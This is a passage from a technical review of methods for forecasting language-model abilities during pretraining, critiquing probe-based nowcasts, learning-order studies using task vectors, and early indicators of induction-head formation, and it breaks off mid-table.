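The probe study's results also fit this explanation. At step 800,000, the probe from step 200,000 scored slightly higher than a fresh probe on both MMLU (0.680 against 0.674) and HumanEval (0.920 against 0.916). The fresh probe would usually score higher if probes relied on something specific to each checkpoint. On BBH, a probe limited to the lowest 8 of the model's 32 layers scored 0.789, close to the full probe's 0.801.

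The results on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, are odder. Liu and colleagues trained probes at several points during the later training of OLMo 3's Instruct version. On checkpoint 200, two probes scored 0.535 and 0.543. On checkpoint 300, three probes all scored about 0.648. The scores varied much more with the test checkpoint than with when the probe was trained. We would expect this if all the probes ranked the 98 test questions in much the same way and the set of solved questions varied, but confirming it would require the individual predictions.

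None of this proves that the probe measures only difficulty. Two controls would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues report neither in the main experiments or the appendices.

One baseline is a text-only predictor, trained on the same questions and pass rates but without the checkpoint's hidden states. If it reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the last checkpoint, the hidden states would be adding almost nothing to the probe's AUROC of 0.751. A stronger variant could use other models' results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of 102 language models, then used those estimates to score between 61 and 94 pretraining checkpoints from each of six other models. The same kind of estimate could rank questions for a new run before it starts.

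The other missing control is each question's earlier pass rate. Someone at step 200,000 can sample answers to the test questions and predict that the model will later solve the same ones it solves now. This carries the last value forward for each question, as Biderman and colleagues did for each memorised passage. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the model might solve 45 at both checkpoints, 40 at neither, 12 only at the later one and 3 only at the earlier one. This prediction is correct for 45 of the 57 questions solved later and 40 of the 43 not solved. Its AUROC is the average of these two rates, or 0.86. A baseline with no internal measurements would then beat the probe easily, even though 15% of the answers had changed.

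For practical use, Liu and colleagues recommend training the probe directly on the evaluation questions, since a developer who always uses the same benchmark doesn't need the probe to work on new questions. Earlier pass rates matter even more in this setup, because the probe can memorise each question's early pass rate and repeat it at every later checkpoint.

### Scoring only the questions that changed

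In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same confound in a closely related experiment. They studied methods that estimate how confident a model should be in an answer. They trained some of these on OLMo 3 checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining and tested them on checkpoints from 40% onwards. Like the submodel probe, the methods had access to the later checkpoint when making their estimates.

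The proposed remedy is a contrast set, which contains only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. Question difficulty doesn't help a predictor on this set, because a score based only on the question is the same at both checkpoints and so can't show which one answered correctly.

The results differ considerably on the contrast set. Wang and colleagues compared two methods on Jeopardy questions for the open model Marin 8B. The first used the probability the model gave its own answer. The second used a confidence estimator trained on the later checkpoints being tested, which no forecaster could have. Over all questions, the first had an AUROC of 0.886 and the second 0.890, so the first seems to leave almost no room for improvement. On the contrast set, the figures were 0.760 and 0.825. Estimators trained only on early checkpoints also fell short on the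 contrast sets, even where they did well over all questions.

Contrast sets are also biased, because models usually improve during training. A rule that ignores the question and gives later checkpoints higher confidence scored 0.783 on Marin 8B's contrast set for TriviaQA, but 0.547 over all questions. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives equal weight to questions the model gained and questions it lost, on which this rule scores zero.

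Liu and colleagues could apply the same test to their probe. They could take every question whose outcome changed between steps 200,000 and 1.4 million and check whether the frozen probe gives a higher prediction at the checkpoint that solves it.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect a positive result. It used hidden states from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct. Across different questions, the hidden states did about as well as a baseline that used features of the question, but they also helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information beyond the question's difficulty, and an ordinary AUROC over many questions can't isolate that information.

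### The noise test

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues did separate the model from the questions by using noise to make the model worse while keeping the questions the same. The model's accuracy fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the probe's average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.456.

The probe predicted a drop of 0.060, about 29% of the actual drop of 0.206. A predictor that used only the text would have predicted no drop, so the probe's output does depend on the state of the model. However, the probe may not be measuring competence, since noise could also shift its output by pushing the hidden states outside the range it was trained on.

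The probe's error was 0.164, compared with 0.206 for a baseline that assumes accuracy stayed at 0.498, which gives a skill score of 0.20. That is a small gain, given that the probe had access to the damaged model's hidden states. AUROC is a poor measure for this purpose because it barely changed during the test. A team that tracked only AUROC would have concluded that the probe was working normally while it overestimated the model's accuracy by 16 percentage points.

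### Cheap monitoring

The probe's main advantage is speed. Generating and marking answers for one pretraining checkpoint took 0.78 hours, while the probe took 0.05 hours, almost 16 times less. The time saved grows when models write longer answers, and the probe was 232 times faster for the Think version of OLMo 3, which reasons at length before answering.

For the base model, generating the training labels took 5.9 hours and training the probe took 2.5 hours. The probe saves 0.73 hours per checkpoint, so it makes up for that time after about 12 checkpoints. For the Think model, preparation took almost 115 hours, but the probe made up for it after nine checkpoints.

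A developer could instead save time by generating answers to only a random sample of the questions. Liu and colleagues found that the probe estimated average accuracy better overall than a 2% sample did. On HumanEval, the probe's error was 0.026 and the sample's was 0.231. But 2% of 64 test problems is about one problem, so the sample was unlikely to give an accurate estimate.

The 2% figure also seems too low. Liu and colleagues assumed 50 evaluations. Spreading the 8.4 hours of preparation over these and adding the probe's running time gives about 0.22 hours per checkpoint, enough to generate answers to roughly 28% of the test questions. On MMLU, that is nearly 4,000 questions, and their average would have a standard error below 0.01, compared with the probe's error of 0.016. With equal computing time, plain sampling would probably be more accurate on a large benchmark, while the probe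 might keep its advantage on a small one.

Training the probe on less data requires less preparation but can worsen its predictions. With 20% of the data, AUROC stayed about the same on MMLU but fell from 0.782 to 0.625 on MBPP.

The probe is therefore most useful during a long run with frequent checkpoints, when generating answers takes a lot of compute and a team wants a quick indication of accuracy between full evaluations. It shouldn't replace those evaluations for detecting falls in accuracy. In the noise test, a team that investigated whenever predicted accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points would have missed a real fall of 21 points.

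### Turning the probe into a forecast

The simplest change is to give the probe no hidden states from later checkpoints. The forecaster would run the test questions through the checkpoint from step 200,000 and score the predictions of the probe trained on that checkpoint against the last checkpoint's pass rates. If AUROC stayed near 0.751, the later hidden states would have contributed little to the ranking.

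This would be a real forecast but probably not a good one, because the probe learned to predict the current pass rate. It would predict no overall improvement, and a forecaster could measure the current pass rate without the probe.

A better design trains the probe to look ahead. With a cutoff at step 400,000 and a target at step 800,000, the forecaster would proceed as follows:

1. Record the hidden states of the checkpoint from step 200,000 on the training questions.
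2. Train the probe to predict from them the pass rates at step 400,000, when the model has had twice as much training.
3. Give this probe the hidden states of the checkpoint from step 400,000 on the test questions, and record its predictions for step 800,000.
4. Generate answers with the checkpoint from step 800,000 and score the predictions.

Everything in the first three steps is available at the cutoff, and Liu and colleagues have already evaluated all three checkpoints. The design requires a probe trained on hidden states from step 200,000 to work on those from step 400,000. In their transfer test, the ordinary submodel probe had an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.749 for a fresh probe. The design also assumes that the second doubling of training changes pass rates much as the first did, which may be wrong if learning has slowed.

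The baselines would be the pass rate at step 400,000, adjusted for the average gain since step 200,000, and a text-only network trained on the same labels as the probe. The most informative comparison would use only the test questions the model failed in all eight attempts at step 400,000. The forecaster can identify these questions at the cutoff but can't rank them by pass rate, because all their pass rates are zero. If the probe identified the ones the model later solved, and did so better than the text-only network, the hidden states would have revealed progress that wasn't yet visible in the model's answers.

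## Predicting the learning curves of held-out tasks

The submodel probe needs marked answers from a benchmark before it can predict results on new questions from that benchmark. A forecaster may also want predictions for a task that wasn't used in the fitting. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the whole learning curve of such a task, which shows a model's accuracy on it throughout training. (This team did not develop the submodel probe.) Many of their predicted curves resemble the real ones. But the method uses the other tasks' scores from the entire run, so it reconstructs learning curves after the fact rather than forecasting them.

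### Ninety-one small tasks

The study tests the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, the idea that language models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before combinations of them, and that this order is similar from one model to the next.

The researchers wrote 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and finding a fact in a short passage. The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple ones together, so the researchers know the components of each. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines a change of verb form with capitalisation, and turning the Spanish "hola" into "olleh" combines translation with reversal.

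They tested nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights: three from Pythia, three from OLMo 2, one from OLMo 3, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal. For each, they took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion tokens for Pythia. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, they were 50 billion tokens apart, or 15 billion for Pythia. Pythia may learn many simple tasks before the second of these checkpoints, since van der Wal and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their small models' probe scores came before step 10,000, or about 21 billion tokens.

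The models learned copying first, then string operations, finding facts and working out what a pronoun refers to, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. With emergence defined as passing 80% accuracy, the Spearman correlation between the orders in which tasks emerged in two models averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93.

The study lists nine models, which form only 36 pairs. The other nine pairs involve Pythia-2.8B, which is in the table of correlations but not in that list. Li and Xun found that some published checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B contain the wrong weights, and the study doesn't specify which files it used. Wrong weights would make little difference here, because the average without Pythia-2.8B is 0.82.

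Tasks that a model never learns account for part of the agreement, because the researchers ranked all of these tasks joint last. If the same five of ten tasks never emerged in either of two models, and the other five emerged in unrelated orders, the correlation over all ten would still average 0.86. Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks were tied for last, but most of the composites that involve writing a word backwards probably were, because accuracy on these usually stayed at zero. Predicting which tasks will not emerge is useful to a forecaster, but it is different from predicting when the others will.

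### Composites that emerge too early

If skills build on each other, a composite task should not emerge before its components. This held in 54 (71%) of the 76 cases the researchers report. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three before both.

The 71% figure is lenient because a composite counts as in order even if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its components. Such ties are probably common, since the checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. A composite that never emerges would also count as in order if the researchers treated it as they did in the correlations.

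All three composites that emerged before both components involve giving the first letter of something. This may be because the example for the simple task asks for the first letter of a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites start from a single word. Some composites also allow a shortcut. The researchers designed one to depend on translation, but a model asked for the first letter of the Spanish for "hello" can answer correctly by copying the "h", without knowing "hola".

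### Absolute and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends heavily on how the researchers define emergence. They can use an absolute threshold, which is a fixed accuracy such as 80%, or a relative threshold, which is a fraction of the model's best score on the task. The table gives the correlations for the 36 pairs of models under four definitions.

| A task emerges when accuracy | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
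|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| Passes 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Reaches 50% of the model's best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| Reaches 80% of the model's best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

The correlation between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-1.4B falls from 0.716 with the 50% absolute threshold to 0.085 with the 50% relative one.

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds date emergence too early for weak models. If the threshold is half of a model's best score, a model whose accuracy at translating into French peaks at 10% meets it at 5%, when it can translate almost nothing. A model that peaks at 90% has to reach 45%, so the two emergence times describe very different levels of ability.

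Ties could also explain the difference between the absolute and relative correlations. Tasks that neither model learns share last place under an absolute threshold, which raises the correlation. Nearly all of these tasks get an emergence time under a relative threshold, but that time may depend on whether the model happened to get one or two questions right. Recomputing the absolute correlations using only tasks that emerge in both models would show how much of the difference comes from ties.

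Some of the tests are also very short. The basic arithmetic test has ten questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score above 80% on ten questions about 15% of the time. The first checkpoint above the threshold may therefore have passed by chance. Requiring three checkpoints in a row to pass reduces this problem, and the average correlation is still 0.79.

The large drop means we can say that models reach fixed levels of accuracy in a similar order, but not more broadly that skills emerge in the same order. A backtest needs an absolute threshold in any case.

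Before the results were published, Liu (2025) asked in an August thesis proposal, *On the Developmental Science of Language Models*, whether there is a consistent order across models and datasets. The proposal didn't specify a threshold or mention predicting learning curves from internal representations.

### Function vectors

To predict a task's learning curve from the model's internals, the researchers represented the task as a list of numbers. They based this list on function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023).

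A language model will usually continue a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small", although the prompt never names the task. Something in the model's activations must therefore represent "give the opposite". Todd and colleagues looked for this representation in the attention heads, the components of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), by Yin and Steinhardt, uses the same procedure to find the relevant heads. Researchers first average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt might read "hot: short, tall: cold, big:" and no longer demonstrates the task. They run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much this helps the model give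 the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that help most. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

Liu and colleagues used this method for only one of their nine models, OLMo 2 13B. For the other eight, they took the whole hidden state at one layer, at the last token before the answer, and averaged it over prompts. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes this simpler vector, usually called a task vector, from a function vector built from selected heads. The distinction matters because the whole hidden state may also reflect the form of the coming answer, so two tasks with answers in capital letters could have similar vectors even if the model solves them in different ways.

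### From similar vectors to a predicted curve

The prediction assumes that tasks with similar vectors have similar learning curves. The researchers scale every vector to length 1 and convert the distance between two tasks' vectors, v_i and v_j, into a similarity:

K(v_i, v_j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²)

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1. The setting σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

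They then leave out one composite task, c, and predict its accuracy at each point in training from the other tasks' accuracies at the same point. The method is kernel ridge regression:

â_c(t) = k_cᵀ (K_S + λI)⁻¹ y_t

Here y_t lists the other tasks' accuracies after t tokens, K_S contains the similarities between those tasks, and k_c contains their similarities to the left-out task. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

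Suppose there are only three tasks, A, B and the held-out task C. C has a similarity of 0.8 to A and 0.6 to B, while A and B have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives A a weight of 0.60 and B a weight of 0.27. B's weight is less than half of A's because B is less similar to C and partly repeats the information in A. The predicted curve for C is 0.60 times A's curve plus 0.27 times B's.

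| Tokens (billions) | A | B | Predicted C | Actual C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The vectors determine the two weights, which are the same at every point in training, so the predicted curve changes only when the curves of A and B change. For example, the prediction for 300 billion tokens uses A's and B's scores at 300 billion tokens.

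The study's actual settings make the predictions harder to interpret as averages over similar tasks. σ is above 3 for six of the nine models. For Amber it is about 6, which gives two unrelated (perpendicular) vectors a similarity of 0.97. The regression then depends on very small differences between similarities, and because λ is also tiny, it can give some tasks large or negative weights. The researchers explain how they chose each model's layer but not how they chose σ and λ. If they picked the values that best reproduced the left-out curves, the reported errors are too low.

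### A high R² with the wrong accuracy

The researchers repeated the procedure for 26 composite tasks in each model. They first used all the other tasks as inputs, then only the simple ones. The errors are average absolute differences on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | R², all tasks | Error, all tasks | R², simple only | Error, simple only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.681 | 0.195 | 0.717 | 0.301 |
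| OLMo 2 1B | 0.723 | 0.070 | 0.602 | 0.289 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.778 | 0.086 | 0.755 | 0.193 |
| Amber | 0.751 | 0.082 | 0.725 | 0.205 |
| Crystal | 0.676 | 0.133 | 0.568 | 0.315 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.767 | 0.068 | 0.693 | 0.208 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.692 | 0.079 | 0.491 | 0.215 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.812 | 0.136 | 0.789 | 0.194 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.838 | 0.099 | 0.860 | 0.242 |

With all tasks, R² lies between about 0.68 and 0.84 and the error between about 0.07 and 0.20. Individual tasks vary more. In OLMo 2 7B, the prediction for translating French into capitalised English has an R² of 0.99 and an error of 0.017. For translating English into capitalised French, the R² is 0.51 and the error is 0.068.

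The R² that Liu and colleagues report is the square of the Pearson correlation, which measures only how close the points lie to some straight line. If every prediction were exactly 0.3 too high, it would still be 1. R² usually means one minus the ratio of the predictions' squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average, and that measure falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

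In the toy example, the predictions for C are too high by 0.21 to 0.23 throughout. Their squared correlation with the actual scores is nearly 1.00, but their usual R² is 0.09.

The same thing happens in the study's results for Pythia-410M, where using only simple tasks raises the squared correlation (R²) from 0.681 to 0.717 but also raises the average error from 0.195 to 0.301. With an error of that size, a model predicted to reach 70% accuracy could score 40%. For OLMo 2 13B, R² also rises slightly, while the error more than doubles.

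On average across the nine models, leaving out the other composites raises the error from 0.105 to 0.240, while R² falls only from 0.75 to 0.69. Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck and conclude that the composites' curves share something that their simple components don't capture. This may be right, but the composites also include many near-copies of one another. When the held-out task is translating French into capitalised English, for example, the full set still contains the same task from Spanish. Leaving out the other composites removes these near-copies too.

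The study reports no simple baseline for the predicted curves. One such baseline is the average of the other composites' curves, which might also achieve a high R² because rising curves correlate easily. A second control would randomly assign the vectors to the wrong tasks and repeat the regression. Without such comparisons, we can't calculate a skill score or tell how much the vectors contribute.

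### The future scores in the inputs

The method fits its prediction for the left-out task without using that task's scores, but it does use later information in several other ways.

The method relies most on the other tasks' complete curves. To predict a held-out task's accuracy at a trillion tokens, it needs the other tasks' scores at a trillion tokens. Each prediction is therefore a nowcast, like those of the submodel probe, and the method cannot extend the curves past a cutoff.

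The vectors are a less obvious source of later information. Liu and colleagues average activations only over prompts that the model answered correctly. This is reasonable if the aim is to represent how a model performs a task, but a model that can't yet do the task at all has no correct answers to average, and so no vector. The claim that the researchers predicted the curves "without previously evaluating them" also needs qualifying, because to select these prompts they had to mark the model's answers on the held-out task for at least one checkpoint.

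Neither the main text nor the appendices state which checkpoint supplied the vectors. The formulas use one vector per task and don't indicate the point in training, and the appendix lists one layer per model. The vectors had to come from a checkpoint at which the model could answer some prompts correctly on every task, so they most likely came from the last checkpoint or another late one. If so, even the predictions of accuracy at the start of training depend on representations from near the end.

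The researchers also used the whole run to choose the tasks. They discarded tasks whose accuracy barely changed, which in practice meant composites that involve reversal. Twelve of the 38 composites require the model to write a word backwards, which would account for the reduction to 26. A forecaster at the cutoff couldn't have known that accuracy on these tasks would stay flat. Discarding them also removes cases where the method might have predicted an ability that never appeared.

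The researchers smoothed the curves, including the real curves they used for scoring, by averaging each score with its neighbours on both sides. If they measured the smoothing width in checkpoints, about 30% of each smoothed value comes from later checkpoints. So even a curve that stops at the cutoff should be smoothed again using only past scores.

### Requirements for a real backtest

A backtest could use the same regression but would need to give it different inputs. Suppose we want to predict OLMo 3 7B's accuracy on a composite task at 800 billion tokens, with a cutoff at 200 billion.

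1. Extract every vector from the checkpoint at 200 billion tokens or an earlier one. Average over all prompts, including those the model answered wrongly, so that tasks at zero accuracy also have vectors.
2. Choose the layer, σ and λ using an older model, and keep flat tasks in the test.
3. Cut all the curves off at 200 billion tokens and smooth them using only past scores.
4. Forecast the other tasks' accuracies at 800 billion tokens, for example by extending their trends.
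5. Combine these forecasts using the weights from the vectors, and score the result by its absolute error.

The fourth step is the hard part, and the vectors don't help with it. If the forecasts for the other tasks are poor, the combined forecast will usually be poor too. In the toy example, raising the forecasts for A and B by 0.10 each would raise the forecast for C by about 0.09.

Averaging over wrong answers may also weaken the vectors. Before a model can do a task, its activations may represent a simpler one, such as copying the input. An early vector for capitalising French translations would then probably resemble the one for copying, and the regression would predict that the model is about to learn the translation task. A backtest would show how often this happens.

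Others may be able to run some of these tests without repeating the evaluations. The project's Hugging Face page, *elemental tasks*, lists a dataset called "model-trajectories". If it contains every task's scores at each checkpoint, computing the missing baselines would take very little work.

### Copying the order from an older model

The shared order may be the study's most useful result for forecasting. Copying the order from the next smaller model was a strong baseline for Billa's tasks. Here, a forecaster could copy the order from an older model's public checkpoints before the new model's training begins.

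For OLMo 3 7B, with the 80% threshold, this would have worked well:

| Model that supplies the order | Correlation with OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.93 |
| Crystal (7B) | 0.92 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 |
| Amber (7B) | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.75 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 |

Crystal comes from a different developer and its training data contained much more code, but it predicts the order almost as well as OLMo 2 7B. Similar size seems to matter more than being in the same family, since OLMo 2 1B does much worse. The tasks tied for last place also raise these correlations.

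Other research also supports a common order of learning. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models' predictions first match the statistics of very short word sequences and then those of progressively longer ones, whatever the model's design or size. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), models learned grammatical distinctions in the same order across training runs, starting with whether a verb takes an object and ending with relative clauses.

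A forecaster who knows the order in which tasks emerge can use the new model's early progress to estimate when each later task will emerge. Suppose tasks A, B and C emerged in an older model at 20, 60 and 150 billion tokens. In the new model, A emerges at 30 billion and B at 90 billion, so both take 1.5 times as many tokens. With a cutoff at 100 billion tokens, the forecast for C is 1.5 × 150 = 225 billion. If C actually emerges at 200 billion, the error is 25 billion, and an internal indicator would need a smaller error to improve on this forecast.

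This baseline also works for a task that nobody has thought of testing before, because the forecaster can run the new test on the older model's saved checkpoints and get a complete learning curve. Withholding a task from the fitting therefore gives internal measurements no advantage over the copied order unless the forecaster is also barred from using the older model.

Copying the older model's learning order fails for tasks that model never learns, because they all tie for last place. The abilities that people most want to forecast in a model larger than any with public checkpoints are likely to be among these tasks. Function vectors in their present form also fail here, because they require correct answers. A forecaster would need an indicator that can be measured before the first correct answer, such as a probe for an intermediate result.

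The order may also change when the training recipe does. *Logic Before Language* (2026) provides a way to check this. It trained models on formal material, such as logical derivations, before ordinary text, and compared the order in which 17 tasks from the same suite emerged in these models and in one trained only on text. If a new recipe changes the order, the pairs of tasks that changed places would be the best test of an internal measurement, as such pairs were for RankMe. However, a forecaster can identify those pairs only after the run.

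## Forecasting when induction heads form

An indicator that changes before a model's first correct answer is easiest to find when researchers already know how the model does the task. The best-studied example is induction heads, the components that continue a repeated sequence. They rely on a simpler component that forms first, and in very small models, the time when it forms predicts quite precisely when the ability will appear. Public checkpoints show the same order of events but are too far apart to measure how far in advance the simpler component forms.

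### Two heads that work together

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next token. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the token after it, so the hidden state for "sat" records that "cat" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head matches the second "cat" to this record and raises the probability of "sat".

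The same two steps work for any tokens, so researchers test for them with two copies of a random sequence, which the model can't have memorised. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention during the second copy that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. The copy advantage, which measures the resulting behaviour, is how much lower the model's loss is on the second copy than on the first. An advantage of 2 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability the second time.

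Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, and at the same time the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Barez and colleagues place this change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, because an induction head needs information that another head has already written. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps, the improvement shifted along with the formation of the heads. This is stronger evidence that the heads cause the improvement than removing a head from a finished model, which shows only that the finished model relies on it. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

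A forecaster therefore has reason, before the run begins, to expect the previous-token head to form before the induction head. But previous-token heads can also serve other purposes, so an induction head may not follow.

### What the training settings predict

A forecaster can estimate the time of formation before training even starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences in each update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the first bend as the emergence time. They left out three models with very short contexts, in which no induction heads formed, and added six Pythia models. To the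 resulting 35 models they fitted

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before induction heads emerge, B is the batch size and C is the context size. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but each update then contains twice as many tokens, so the model needs about 55% more tokens. Model size made no detectable difference.

The predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because both times are a number of updates multiplied by B × C, which varies enormously between the models. Cross-validation is a better guide. The researchers fitted the equation to 28 models at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven, with an R², in its usual sense, between 0.77 and 0.93.

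The equation seems less accurate for large public runs. For Pythia, which used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, it predicts formation after about 400 updates, or 0.8 to 0.9 billion tokens. But Howe found that the best induction score in Pythia was only 0.019 at step 512, before reaching 0.93 at step 1,000. The first OLMo models used about 4 million tokens per update and a context of 2,048 tokens, for which the equation predicts formation at roughly 1.3 billion tokens. Yet the copy advantage Howe measured in OLMo at 8 billion tokens was only 0.71 nats. Part of the difference comes from how formation is defined, since the equation predicts when a head's score first rises, not when behaviour changes. The equation also omits the learning rate, which affects the timing in small models.

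Individual training examples seem to matter little. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the samples that most influenced induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, not concentrated around the sudden change. When it masked 95% of the samples during the change, the heads continued to develop. This helps explain why an equation that ignores the content of the text can work at all.

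Induction heads form only if the training text contains enough repetition. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred within the context and how often the recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Researchers can therefore set up training runs in which induction heads will not form. They need such runs to measure how often a forecast predicts induction heads that never appear.

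The equation predicts the same emergence time for all runs with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues ran each of six settings with three seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 2% to 16% of the emergence time, if their table uses base-10 logarithms, as it appears to. An internal indicator has to predict this variation to improve on the equation.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

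In Howe's 30 small models, the previous-token head was the internal component that served as an alarm. The study's preregistration consists of dated entries in the author's code repository, and no third party holds a copy.

The models had two layers and learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and passages repeat at varying distances. The distances had to vary because a model could otherwise copy from a fixed number of positions back without an induction head. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. The event being forecast was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations.

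The alarm triggered 825 to 1,125 steps before the event in every run. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. The alarm time had a correlation of 0.977 with the event time (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The loss alarm matched that correlation, but its lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it triggered 25 steps after the event.

The preregistered comparison of the two alarms used only correlation, and on that measure they tied. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and now requires every result to include both correlation and lead time. The preprint gives the loss rule's lead time only at its best threshold, which leaves open how the rule would perform at a higher one. A higher threshold would trigger earlier but might rank the runs less well.

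A baseline that used the model's early copying did much worse. Copying improves slightly before the sudden jump, but the timing of this improvement was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the jump (correlation −0.03). The previous-token head therefore gave information that was not available as early from copying or from the chosen loss threshold.

The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so there was only modest variation to predict, with the slowest run taking 1.31 times as long as the fastest. A forecaster who predicted step 6,525 for every run would have missed by at most 875 steps, and one who added 975 steps to the alarm time would have missed by at most 150. Using these largest errors in place of average errors gives a skill score of 1 − 150/875, or about 0.83. Both rules' constants were chosen with hindsight, from the same 30 runs.

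Identifying the previous-token head before it forms has not worked so far. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through 22 checkpoints each and tested whether the head that later became the previous-token head had unusual weights beforehand. Its weights were not reliably unusual, which the preprint reports as a preregistered negative result. The head formed between about 1 and 4 billion training tokens.

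### Intervals with a known error rate

A forecast of step 6,500 is more useful with a range around it. Howe used split-conformal intervals, which set the width of the range from the forecast's past errors without assuming those errors follow a bell curve.

The procedure uses some runs for calibration and others for testing. For each of 15 calibration runs, we record the number of training steps between the forecast and the actual event. To cover 90% of new runs, we sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (15 + 1) × 0.9 = 14.4, rounded up to 15. With so few runs, this is the largest error. If it is 150 steps, a forecast of step 6,500 becomes an interval from 6,350 to 6,650.

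On average, the conformal intervals cover the event in at least 90% of new runs, provided those runs come from the same process as the calibration runs. This guarantee doesn't hold if the training recipe changes. Coverage also doesn't make a late alarm more useful. Intervals around the loss alarm covered the events too, but the alarm came only about 50 steps before them.

In Howe's test, the intervals had a median width of 300 steps and covered all 15 held-out runs. With 15 runs, the true coverage could still be as low as 82% at the 95% confidence level. The 975-step delay at the centre of the intervals is also the median for all 30 runs, so the held-out runs may have influenced it. Tests on new runs are therefore more convincing.

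### Runs that cannot acquire the ability

All 30 ordinary runs learned induction, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate. Howe therefore trained 15 more runs in which induction could not form. Ten used the same language without repeated passages, which removed the reason to learn induction. The other five had only one layer.

None of the runs without repetition triggered the alarm. Their previous-token scores peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, below the threshold of 0.10. This contradicted another of Howe's preregistered predictions, that the head would form anyway and cause false alarms. Without repetition, the language was too simple for a previous-token head to be useful, because a model could predict the likely next token from the current token alone.

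The next experiment used a "trap" language, in which the probabilities for the next token depend on both the current token and the previous one, so a previous-token head helps even if nothing repeats. Howe predicted that the alarm would now fail, and it did. It went off in all 10 runs that could not acquire induction. The previous-token head crossed the threshold between steps 650 and 4,400 in these runs, but no induction head followed.

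The repaired rule raises an alarm only if the previous-token score and the model's early copying behaviour both pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs of the trap language or in the 10 earlier runs without repetition. In 10 ordinary runs of the trap language, it ranked the emergence times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe fixed the rule before these runs, but after two earlier versions of the trap language had failed to work as intended.

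Across all its experiments, the study reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when it uses the right alarm for each language. The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 9% overall and about 26% for the trap language alone, which had 10 blocked runs. A forecaster with a new kind of data would not know in advance whether the simpler alarm was safe, so the combined rule is the better default.

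### From a fixed delay to a ratio

Howe tested the frozen rules on new runs three times, each time with settings that had not been used to fit them. The last column gives the lowest true coverage compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

| What changed | Forecast interval | Runs covered | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
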